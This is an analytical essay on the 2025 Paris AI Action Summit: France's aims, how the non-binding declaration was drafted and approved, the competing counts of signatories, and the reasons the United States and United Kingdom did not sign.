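# The 2025 Paris AI Action Summit and Europe's Attempt to Bring the United States and China Together on AI Risk

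## The AI summits before Paris and what France set out to do

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was the third in a series of summits at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss what to do about the technology. The summit ended with a non-binding text, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris declaration), which China signed but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

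Most of the companies that build the strongest AI models are American or Chinese, so an international agreement on the dangers of those models would achieve little without both governments. The Paris summit was, in a loose sense, a test of whether a European host could get both to join one agreement, although the French government had many goals for the two-day summit and this was not clearly one of them.

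### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British government called it the AI Safety Summit and focused it on AI risk, meaning severe harm from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Such a model might help terrorists build a weapon of mass destruction, for example, or escape human control. The United States and China both signed the closing declaration, and a handful of companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. South Korea hosted the second summit, mostly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments there to identify and manage the risks of their own systems, but Zhipu was the only Chinese one. The Bletchley summit also led to the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that the Canadian computer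 scientist Yoshua Bengio coordinated. It came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened.

France continued the series but changed the name and most of the format. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared the British and French summits in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, while more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris, including several dozen heads of state. Caroli thought the size made consensus much harder to reach but helped France pursue another goal, drawing attention and investment to its own AI industry.

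The summit closed a week of events, which the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists by day. A scientific conference came first, followed by a weekend of AI and culture for the public and, on 10 February, a large forum at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris. The leaders held their plenary there the next morning, while companies and investors had a business day across town. The official themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier AI risk, once the summit's subject, was now only part of the "trust" theme. Critics objected to this change at the time.

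The delegations were senior. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation and gave his first speech abroad in the job. China, which had sent only a vice minister of science and technology to Bletchley, sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as President Xi Jinping's special representative. The Macau Daily Times reported one analyst's view that Xi wanted a bigger role in AI governance as President Donald Trump pulled back. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke for the EU. The British delegation came without Prime Minister Keir Starmer, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the summit with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and announced that India would host the next one.

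When people speak of "Europe" trying to bring Washington and Beijing together at the Paris summit in February 2025, they mostly mean France. Macron's office ran the preparation and chose the themes. The European Commission and the EU's member states sat on the steering committee and in the working groups, and the EU helped with the organisation through one of its funding programmes.

### February 2025

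Trump took office on 20 January, three weeks before the summit. By the time it opened, he had revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and begun to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement for a second time, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, *Trump, DeepSeek in focus as nations gather at Paris AI summit* (2025). Members of Congress, with China in mind, were calling for new controls on exports of AI chips. A 10 percent American tariff on Chinese goods had just come into force, and Trump was threatening the EU with tariffs too. The White House had also announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in American AI over four years.

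The other shock came from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, which released a model in January that rivalled OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and charged far less for it. Trump called this a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks, his AI adviser, accused DeepSeek of training on stolen OpenAI material. French officials were more encouraged, concluding that newcomers could still compete.

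This timing matters when using Paris to judge Europe's diplomacy. The summit's working groups had started in June 2024, so France did nearly all of its preparation while Biden was president, and then had three weeks with the Trump administration, whose signature it needed. The rivalry between the United States and China was also about as intense as it had been since the summits began. France caused neither problem, and neither has much to do with Europe's skill at this sort of diplomacy.

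### What France said it wanted

*AI Action Summit* (Council of the European Union, 2024), a note that France sent to EU ministers in November 2024, is the earliest full statement of French aims. In the note, which does not name the United States or China, French officials described the summit preparations as a chance to "build an international consensus on AI" among governments, international organisations, companies, academics and civil society. They proposed three main results: a global platform to help countries build up their AI capacity, more environmentally sustainable AI, and a clearer and more inclusive system of global governance.

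By January France had settled on three objectives, which barely changed afterwards: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI; AI that did less damage to the environment; and effective and inclusive global governance. A US–China agreement could plausibly fall only under the third. The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* presented it as a problem that only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. "Inclusive" governance meant including those 119 countries. The organisers proposed to coordinate the existing initiatives and bring the missing countries in, rather than create a single new body or treaty.

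According to the press kit's introduction, the summit would "enable a dialogue with a large number of countries", with the United States and China named first, followed by the major emerging countries and partners from every continent. This is the kit's one sentence about the two powers, and it falls outside the numbered aims. The sentence is missing from a very similar Élysée text of 7 February that IEU Monitoring (2025) reposted, but this is weak evidence because the text may simply have been shortened. Still, if the organisers had seen US–China agreement as the summit's main purpose, they would probably have given it more than half a sentence.

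The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) records French MPs questioning Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, on 5 February. Asked what concrete result to expect, Bouverot said the goal was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. The diplomatic aims were to clarify who leads on which aspects of AI and to have the final declaration reflect a consensus on inclusive development. Bouverot also said France wanted a "third way", distinct from the Americans and the Chinese, based on smaller open-source models for particular uses. A government can pursue a third way and still help the other two agree, but these aims are in tension because it would be competing with both countries while trying to be useful to them.

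Julien Nocetti, an adviser in the foreign ministry's policy planning centre who was speaking in a personal capacity, came closest at that hearing to describing France as a mediator. Nocetti counted more than 300 governance initiatives around the world and said the objective was for France to be able to unblock situations and propose a model of governance, as had happened with the oceans and the internet. But Nocetti was referring to the overlap among those initiatives, not to relations between the United States and China. Nocetti described the two countries as presenting Europe with competing offers and wondered how well Europe could resist them.

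Macron said similar things in interviews. "We are not in the race today," he told CNN in the week before the summit (Ataman and Quest, *Europe 'not in the AI race today,' French President Macron says*). He said the summit should be a "wake up call" and that Europe had to "bridge the gap with the United States and China on AI". By this he meant that Europe should catch up with them. He told the Indian outlet Firstpost, as quoted in Entrepreneur, that he respected both countries and wanted to work with them, then added, "we want to depend on no one." On the first evening of the summit, he spoke of working with the United States, China and India "whatever the geopolitics will be" (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). This was the warmest of these remarks, but he was addressing investors, companies and start-ups, and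 most of the rest of the speech was about data centres, nuclear power and why they should choose France.

People involved in the summit told Reuters anonymously that a non-binding communiqué with American, Chinese and other signatures was under negotiation and would be a big achievement, so the organisers did want both countries to sign. France also had some reason to think they would. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had argued the previous July that China and India found France a more reliable and less judgmental partner than Washington or Brussels, and pointed to a joint declaration on AI governance that France and China had published that May. Yet in the same Reuters story, an official in Macron's office said the purpose was to give a voice to countries around the world, "not only the US and China". The question of whether Trump's administration could find common ground with Beijing came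 from the reporters, who opened the story with it.

People close to the summit privately hoped it would bring Washington and Beijing together, but the November note, the January objectives and the press kit do not list this among its aims. Macron talked about the summit a great deal that winter and may have expressed the hope more strongly elsewhere. The French Foreign Ministry's later memo on the results is consistent with the documents. In it, the ministry illustrated its governance aim with an informal meeting of the 44 members of the Global Partnership on AI, an existing intergovernmental forum, at which seven more states, including Cambodia, Malta and Rwanda, announced an interest in joining.

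### Convening, brokering and the four measures

France tried to get a broad consensus text and wanted both the United States and China to sign it, so it is reasonable to ask whether it achieved this. But it would be unfair, on this evidence, to say that France set out to unite the two powers and failed.

A convener gets governments to attend a meeting and agree there on something they would not have agreed on separately. A broker is a third party that helps two rivals reach an agreement with each other. Algeria was a broker in the Iran hostage crisis, when its diplomats carried terms between Washington and Tehran until the two reached a settlement in January 1981. A convener does not have to mediate in this way, since the United States and China could both sign a declaration in Paris without discussing it with each other or making any concessions.

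Before the summit, France described plans to bring countries together. Paris is therefore a fair test of whether a European host could get the United States and China to attend a large meeting and sign general principles at an unusually bad moment. It is a much weaker test of whether Europe could broker a deal, since none of the French statements above describes an attempt to work out terms between the two. It also provides only a little evidence about an agreement on AI risk, because France was not asking anyone to sign one.

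The success of these summits can be judged by several measures. Attendance covers which governments came and at what rank, and signature covers which of them endorsed the closing text. Paris passed on attendance, with Vance and Zhang both present, but failed on signature when the United States declined to sign. A third measure is how much the text contains about severe harm from frontier AI, and whether it calls for any action. Stronger content on AI risk can reduce the number of signatures, because the easiest way to get governments to sign is to leave out whatever they might refuse.

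The last measure is follow-through, meaning what governments and companies later did because of what they had agreed. It takes the longest to appear and is the easiest to forget, and it sometimes happens without a treaty or any promise between states. Many of the companies that signed the voluntary commitments in Seoul had kept them by the time of the Paris summit, according to CSIS, but none chose to present its safety framework there.

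## What the Paris declaration said and who signed it

The Paris declaration is short and very general. The Élysée's press service released the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on 11 February. It has roughly 800 words in six numbered paragraphs, followed by a list of signatories. A footnote to the title limits the text to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits, so the signatories took no position on military AI.

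### The six paragraphs

In the first paragraph, the signatories call the rapid development of AI a "major paradigm shift" and announce that they have "launched concrete actions" to serve the public interest and narrow digital divides. They connect this to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and to the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, which concerns development finance and is separate from the Paris climate agreement. The pact came out of a summit that Macron hosted in 2023. The signatories also favour "open AI models in compliance with countries [sic] frameworks". Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open model, but the reference to national frameworks leaves each government free to restrict such models.

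In paragraph 2, the signatories call for AI that is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and for helping developing countries build their own capacity. The text does not define any of these adjectives.

The third paragraph takes up nearly half the declaration. It begins with a list of existing initiatives at the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. Then come six priorities:

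- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation, without too much concentration in the market
- good effects on jobs and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- better coordination of international governance

Three actions are meant to carry out these priorities. The most concrete is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which would support shared resources such as data, models and computing power and reduce duplication among existing projects. A footnote lists its nine founding members, which include neither the United States nor China: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India.

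On AI's energy use, the declaration mostly records that the signatories had discussed the subject "at a Summit for the first time". They also welcomed an observatory on it at the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. The agency's director, Fatih Birol, announced that the observatory would open on 10 April and gather data on AI's electricity needs worldwide, Climate Action reported. The signatories also recognised a need to know more about how AI affects jobs and proposed a network of observatories to study this. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, described the network as a voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge.

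Paragraph 4 covers governance, so it would have been the most natural place for an agreement on AI risk between Washington and Beijing. The signatories recognise the need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues", talks that include companies and civil society as well as governments. They want a "global reflection" on safety, sustainable development, innovation, international law (including humanitarian and human rights law), gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. Safety is listed first but gets no more detail than linguistic diversity. The signatories also reaffirm their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both at the UN. The General Assembly had already adopted both ideas in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, with American support.

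The declaration's paragraph on trust and safety is three sentences long, about 70 words. The signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety, praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. They promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which roughly means the spread of false or manipulated information, and to continue work on transparency. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the declaration. In Seoul, governments had said they would try to work out, before the Paris summit, at what point a frontier model becomes severely dangerous. The Paris text does not mention such thresholds. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, pointed out this omission the week before the summit.

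Paragraph 6 lists forthcoming events at which governments could follow up: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO ethics forum in Thailand, the 2025 World AI Conference and the UN's AI for Good summit. The World AI Conference takes place every year in Shanghai with the Chinese government's backing, although the declaration mentions neither Shanghai nor China. The list was already complete in the January drafts, which explains why it omits the Indian summit that Modi announced in Paris.

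### What binds anyone

The declaration is not legally binding. The European Commission had told EU governments the previous November that any summit statement would be a "non-binding instrument", according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). The signatories affirm, recognise, commend, note and look forward, but they set no deadlines, pledge no money and create no duty to report. A government that ignored the text would face no procedure. The closest they come to a promise about their own future conduct is the sentence on information integrity and transparency, in which they undertake only to continue what they were already doing.

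Signing did not commit a government to the three actions. Italy agreed to the declaration but reserved the right to decide later whether to join the public interest platform. Governments that did not sign could still join other summit projects. The United Kingdom joined a coalition for sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity, according to The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* (2025).

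The declaration was not legally binding, so China's signature is weak evidence that Beijing accepted any constraint on its AI companies. The American refusal is harder to dismiss, because Washington turned down a text that would not have obliged it to do anything.

### How the text was made

Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs, and Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's IT ministry, chaired the summit's working group on governance. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that the group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, and met for seven months. It does not name the states, so it is unclear whether American or Chinese officials took part.

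The group's job was to look for points of consensus and map what AI governance covers, where the gaps are and where existing efforts overlap. Its members understood from the start that governance could take forms other than regulation, such as codes of conduct, voluntary commitments or open standards. This probably made it easier for so many participants to stay involved. Singh and Verdier, the two chairs, called the exchanges on how countries might make their standards and policies compatible "inconclusive", although this question is closer to what an international agreement would need. They also thought the world needed a designed system of AI governance, but admitted that the group had not properly debated this.

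The group then compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, based on self-reports from the organisations running them. Its rapporteurs felt they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify these declarations" and decided not to publish the review. They gave it instead to the group's members, the organisations concerned and the diplomats working on the UN's Global Digital Compact. The drafts show an odd change in the declaration, which this decision may explain.

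Singh and Verdier did not claim that their group wrote the declaration. French officials presumably did most of the drafting, with comments from many governments, but only the EU's part is well documented. EU ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate on 2 December 2024. The Commission then took drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments. Austria sent comments on 31 January, according to the file list in the Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People* (2025). On 4 February the Commission submitted what it called the final version, which incorporated feedback from the national delegations.

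On 5 February the EU member states' ambassadors in Brussels agreed to approve the text by written procedure, in which governments vote by email without a meeting. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) went out the same day, with a deadline of noon on 6 February. The Council's secretariat extended the deadline to 5 p.m. in *Schriftliches Verfahren zur Billigung der Erklärung* (2025), and then to noon on 7 February in a second notice with the same title. The procedure closed at 7:09 p.m. on 6 February with every member state in favour, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025).

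The notices contain no reason for the two extensions. A last-minute dispute or slow replies could explain them equally well, since the first deadline gave 27 governments little more than a day to reply. The only reservation on record is Italy's about the public interest platform, which was simply that "there are not enough details about it available to date".

By that evening, four days before the summit opened, the EU had approved a specific text. France could probably still make small changes, but a large concession to Washington, such as removing the references to the environment, would have risked sending the text back to 27 governments over a weekend.

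### What changed between the drafts

Three versions of the declaration are public: the leaked draft of 30 January, the text that EU governments approved, and the final version. The approved text is in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Council circulated it on 7 February, the day after the vote, and said the only update was a minor change to the title.

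The final text differs very little from this version. It replaces the placeholder "XX countries" with "over 100 countries", changes one sentence in paragraph 4, and adds a list of signatories and two footnotes, one with the founding members of the public interest platform and one on the phrase "multistakeholder dialogues". The rest is word for word the same, including a typing error in the passage on jobs ("though the creation of network of Observatories").

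In the Council's version, the sentence was "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." In the final text, the signatories instead "take notes of" discussions in "international fora where AI governance is examined". The new wording is weaker because the signatories no longer claim joint work and only acknowledge discussions elsewhere.

The draft that Transformer published, dated 30 January, already had the "take notes" sentence. That makes it less likely that a government, most obviously the United States, asked for the change between 7 and 11 February. Either the wording changed and then changed back, or two versions were circulating at once and the EU approved one that the organisers did not use. A more ordinary explanation for dropping the sentence is that the Singh and Verdier group had decided to keep its review of governance initiatives private, and it would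 have been awkward for the declaration to advertise a mapping exercise that nobody outside could read. This is a guess, since none of the drafts records who proposed what.

The footnote on "multistakeholder dialogues" is just as hard to trace to a particular government. It ties the phrase to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN meeting held in two parts in 2003 and 2005. Governments agreed there that companies and civil society should have a role in running the internet, but that states had authority over public policy. China and many other governments have long liked this division, and any of them could have asked for the footnote.

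The six paragraphs are identical in the leaked draft and the final text, except for the number of countries and the footnotes. Any discussions among diplomats in the last twelve days changed almost none of the wording.

In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, recalled a Times of London report, published during the summit, that the United States had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable), the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations. If the report is right, France did not meet the last two conditions, because the final text refers repeatedly to the UN and to sustainability. The text does leave out existential risk, but so did the draft of 30 January, ten days into the Trump administration. American officials might have got the subject removed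 even earlier, but it seems more likely that the organisers had never planned to include it, since Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer.

The American refusal was also predictable. France had been publicly warned some days before the summit that the United States might not sign because of the wording, but kept it. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI safety institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". He said that if the final version was similar, signing it would not be in the new American administration's interests, and the United Kingdom should consider declining too. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, was more positive, calling the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public interest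 platform "promising".

### Counting the signatories

Published counts of the signatories range from 57 to 64. Much of the confusion comes from the list of 73 numbered entries that the Élysée attached to the declaration on the day. The first 58 entries are countries, but Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing, so the list names only 57. The other 15 are international organisations, including the UN, UNESCO and the OECD, and non-governmental bodies such as Sciences Po, a French university, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

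A corrected list soon replaced it. The version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists Estonia once, includes Cambodia, and ends with only two organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's French translation, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), has the same list. With 58 countries and the two organisations, there are 60 signatories.

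Comparing the two lists explains most of the published figures. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, wrote of "fifty-seven states and bodies such as the UN", which matches the press list once the duplicate Estonia entry is removed. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* gives the correct number of countries for either list. The Guardian's figure of 60 signatories is also correct, but the 60 "countries" in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* must include the two regional bodies. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives both 60 and 64. Counting from the top of the press list through the Council of Europe gives 64, which may be the source of that number.

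The best-supported count of signatories is 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, though the final total could be slightly higher. CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs", and Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025) also reported 61 signatories. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* reported 62. Two days after the summit, Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Some of these higher counts may be mistakes, but a few countries may also have signed late, since the Élysée had told reporters that more might sign in the hours after the summit.

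The 58 include all 27 EU member states, so nearly half of the countries on the list belonged to a bloc that had approved the text before the summit began. This makes the total a little less impressive as a measure of France's ability to bring countries together. Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey had all signed at Bletchley Park but, like the United States and the United Kingdom, are not on the Paris list. The absence of those four does not prove that they refused.

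### What each government could like or dislike

Beijing had plenty to welcome in the declaration. Much of the text is about helping developing countries build AI capacity, and it gives the main role in future talks to the UN, where China has a Security Council veto and many allies in the General Assembly. The line about open models "in compliance with countries frameworks" leaves Chinese controls alone. The stated hope of "avoiding market concentration" would appeal to any government whose companies are trying to catch up with American ones. The declaration also mentions the Shanghai conference as a place to follow up.

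The language on human rights in paragraphs 2 and 4 was the most likely problem for China. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) noted that China's signature surprised some observers. Yet the state news agency Xinhua repeated the phrase "human rights-based" when it described what the signatories had agreed, in a report China Daily published as *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), so China evidently saw no need to hide the wording.

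It is difficult to find a phrase in the declaration that Britain would have objected to. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The declaration even includes a compliment to the summit that Britain hosted. The government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The text partly supports these complaints. In paragraph 4 the signatories list subjects for reflection without deciding who should do what about any of them, and the words "national security" do not appear anywhere in the declaration.

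Some of the text should have suited the US government. The signatories want innovation to "thrive", link AI to productivity and "industrial recovery", and describe the companies' safety commitments as voluntary. Vance attacked "excessive regulation" in his speech, but the declaration does not contain the word "regulation".

Still, an American official looking for objections could have found one in nearly every paragraph. The phrase "avoiding market concentration" sounds like a complaint about American technology companies. "Information integrity" is close to what Vance mocked as policing "so-called misinformation". Signatories also said they looked forward to a conference in Shanghai. The official might also have objected to the references to UN bodies, gender equality and the energy observatory. CSIS mentioned reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity,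 diversity and the environment. France could have cut gender equality or the Shanghai conference and still had a declaration on its chosen themes. Inclusion and the environment would have been much harder to give up, because they had been among France's objectives since January and "inclusive" and "sustainable" are both in the title.

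## Why the United States and the United Kingdom declined

The US government never gave a formal reason for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* reported on the day that the US had given no explanation, and Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, wrote afterwards that Washington had declined to give its reasons. The British government explained its refusal and kept to the same explanation for months, though it puzzled several observers.

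The reasons for the American refusal therefore have to be inferred from Vance's speech that morning and from press reports, mostly without named sources, about what American officials disliked in the text. The speech and the reports overlap less than one might expect.

### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes at the Grand Palais on 11 February. According to the full transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety but about "AI opportunity". He thought conferences on new technology were often too cautious, and that AI called for the opposite attitude more clearly than any breakthrough he had seen. He listed four priorities for the Trump administration:

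- keeping American AI "the gold standard" worldwide and making the United States the partner other countries choose when they adopt AI
- avoiding "excessive regulation", which could kill the industry just as it was taking off
- keeping AI free of ideological bias, and preventing anyone from turning American AI into a tool of authoritarian censorship
- making sure that AI creates jobs for American workers

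Vice President JD Vance said that the United States had every component needed to build AI, from chip design to finished applications, and that the administration would ensure that the most powerful systems were American and ran on chips designed and made by Americans. He expected more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028 to go to the United States.

Vance was most specific about regulation, mainly the EU's. He complained that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, forced American companies to take down posts and police "so-called misinformation". He said the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, left small firms facing endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some avoided this by blocking European users. He had also heard that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the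 screws" on American technology companies, which he said America "cannot and will not accept". He did not mention the AI Act, the EU's law specifically about AI.

Vance had two complaints about AI safety. The first was that the companies asking for safety rules are often the ones already ahead, so governments should ask whether a rule protects the public or the company. Large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups, but a rule that helps them can also prevent a disaster, so this argument does not establish whether frontier AI is dangerous. His second complaint was that safety was a distraction. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end of his speech, he added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window".

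Vance came closest to giving a view of AI risk in the story that closed his speech. The day before, he had held a sabre that once belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands", and that he thought of AI similarly. If a technology's danger depends mainly on who holds it, the sensible policy is to keep it away from adversaries, and agreeing limits with them has little point. This view leaves out the risk of losing human control of AI, which could happen no matter who holds it.

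Vance's passage on China fits that view, although he never named the country. He said that some "authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, spy on people and spread propaganda. He said the administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He also warned other governments that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term", citing cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. The Guardian noted that Zhang, the Chinese vice premier, was sitting a few yards away.

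Still, Vance did not reject every common rule. He said the United States did not want or need to "go it alone" and that the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, treated this as the most important part of the speech because it left open the possibility of working with Europe. In a discussion of Vance's comments on workers and competition, POLITICO's *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025) quoted Chloe Autio, an AI policy consultant who attended the summit, as calling the speech "a lot more balanced" than some people had expected.

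It is unclear how much weight to give Vance's phrase "international regulatory regimes", because he named no treaty, institution or rule. The closest he came to a proposal was to invite other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". An agreement to follow that model could be a real one, but it would mainly restrain regulators and would fall far short of the United States and China accepting limits on their strongest models.

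Vance also did not mention the Paris declaration, the UN, climate change or inclusion. The closest he came to the declaration's language on diversity was a complaint about image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. In a news report, Hallam explained the US refusal to sign only by quoting the speech. That inference is reasonable, but the declaration contains none of the rules Vance attacked, and the organisers had kept new regulation off the agenda, according to the Reuters preview in the Cyprus Mail. The speech is good evidence of the administration's general attitude but weaker evidence of why it rejected the declaration.

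### What American officials reportedly disliked

The Times of London's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* gave the most specific same-day account of the objections. It reported that the Trump administration opposed the phrase "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed France to remove such language, along with the passages on openness and ethics and the reference to "international frameworks". CSIS heard much the same, and also heard of objections to language on multilateralism and diversity. According to the earlier Times report that Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled, the Americans also objected to any mention of existential risk.

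None of these accounts names an American official, and they may all come from the same few people. They are still plausible, because an administration that was leaving the Paris climate agreement would have found even the declaration's title awkward. Reporters also described the American unease before the refusal, so they did not simply infer it from Vance's speech.

Four days before the speech, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), citing three anonymous sources, that no technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models, would travel to Paris. The administration had also cancelled plans for officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security to attend. Vance's delegation included people who knew AI policy well, such as Lynne Parker and Sriram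 Krishnan of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but not the officials whose job was to study severe risks.

Their absence probably did not affect the decision not to sign, which was political, but it left foreign officials who wanted to discuss testing frontier models with fewer Americans to talk to. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology and sat on the summit's steering committee, told POLITICO it was "stunning" that discussion of safe and reliable AI had been left to the Chinese.

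### Could any host have won the American signature?

If no host could have persuaded the Trump administration to sign in February 2025, the refusal tells us almost nothing about France, or about Europe. Worldcrunch's *Why The Paris AI Summit Was Far More About Politics Than Technology* comes close to this view. It called the declaration the first international document drafted since Trump's return, and treated the refusal as one more sign that his administration rejected multilateralism. Spelled out in full, the argument would go roughly like this:

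1. The administration was three weeks old and had not finished writing its own AI policy.
2. It distrusted multilateral agreements in general.
3. It saw AI as a contest with China, so it had a reason not to endorse shared principles alongside Beijing.
4. Any text that dozens of governments would sign was bound to include language the administration opposed.
5. Refusing a non-binding text would cost it very little, and the host had nothing to offer in exchange for a signature.
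6. So no host could have won the signature.

The Trump administration's newness was a good reason for caution. Vance told the summit that the administration was still developing its AI action plan, and officials who have not settled a policy at home will be wary of endorsing one abroad. But this better explains why France could not negotiate for long than why the United States declined, because even a very new government can sign non-binding principles it likes.

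The Trump administration distrusted multilateral agreements, but not enough to rule out all of them. It had withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and reportedly disliked references to the UN. Yet Vance asked for international regimes of some kind, and the administration signed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, though its attitude may have softened by then.

There is less evidence that the United States declined because China signed than Vance's speech might suggest. Vance warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian regimes, but his examples were purchases of equipment. A government can refuse to buy Chinese cameras and still sign a statement of principles alongside China. The United States had signed one with China at Bletchley Park under Biden. The Times reported that Vance walked out of Macron's gala dinner in protest at comments by China, so tensions were evidently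 high. But none of the reports about the summit text lists China's signature among the American objections.

The argument that Paris needed the language on inclusion and sustainability is strong, given France's aims and the EU's early approval of the text. A different host might not have needed it, since a smaller summit with other themes could have left out both subjects. European leaders had moved some way towards the American position on regulation, but the United States still did not sign. Macron and von der Leyen both promised to cut red tape, and Vance said he was pleased to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the discussions.

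The summit statement had little legal effect, so it was easy for Washington to refuse and would also have been easy to sign. The decision therefore depended on the wording and on how a signature would look at home, and a host has some control over the wording.

The main objection is that France could have offered a narrower text. If The Times was right that American officials asked for particular phrases to be removed, this suggests the United States was open to signing on certain conditions. A government that had already decided to refuse any text would have had little reason to edit the draft. This is not conclusive, because diplomats often work on a text that their leaders later reject, and the Americans may have made requests they expected France to turn down. France kept the phrases, so it is not known whether the United States would have signed without them.

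Vance could have signed a declaration based largely on points he had made himself, which said that AI should help workers, that small companies should be able to compete with large ones, that the industry needs reliable energy, and that the internet should be safe for children. It would have been bland, but so was the declaration France published, which already covered jobs and market concentration. POLITICO noted that competition was one subject on which Washington partly agreed with everyone else.

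The United States could have sent an ambassador, or nobody, so Vice President Vance's attendance shows that the administration valued the audience. He had other reasons to be in Europe, though, so his presence is not evidence that the administration was open to a joint text. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reported that he was using the summit, and a security conference in Munich later that week, to display Trump's "forceful new style of diplomacy", and that the Paris visit included talks on Ukraine. He also left soon after his own speech.

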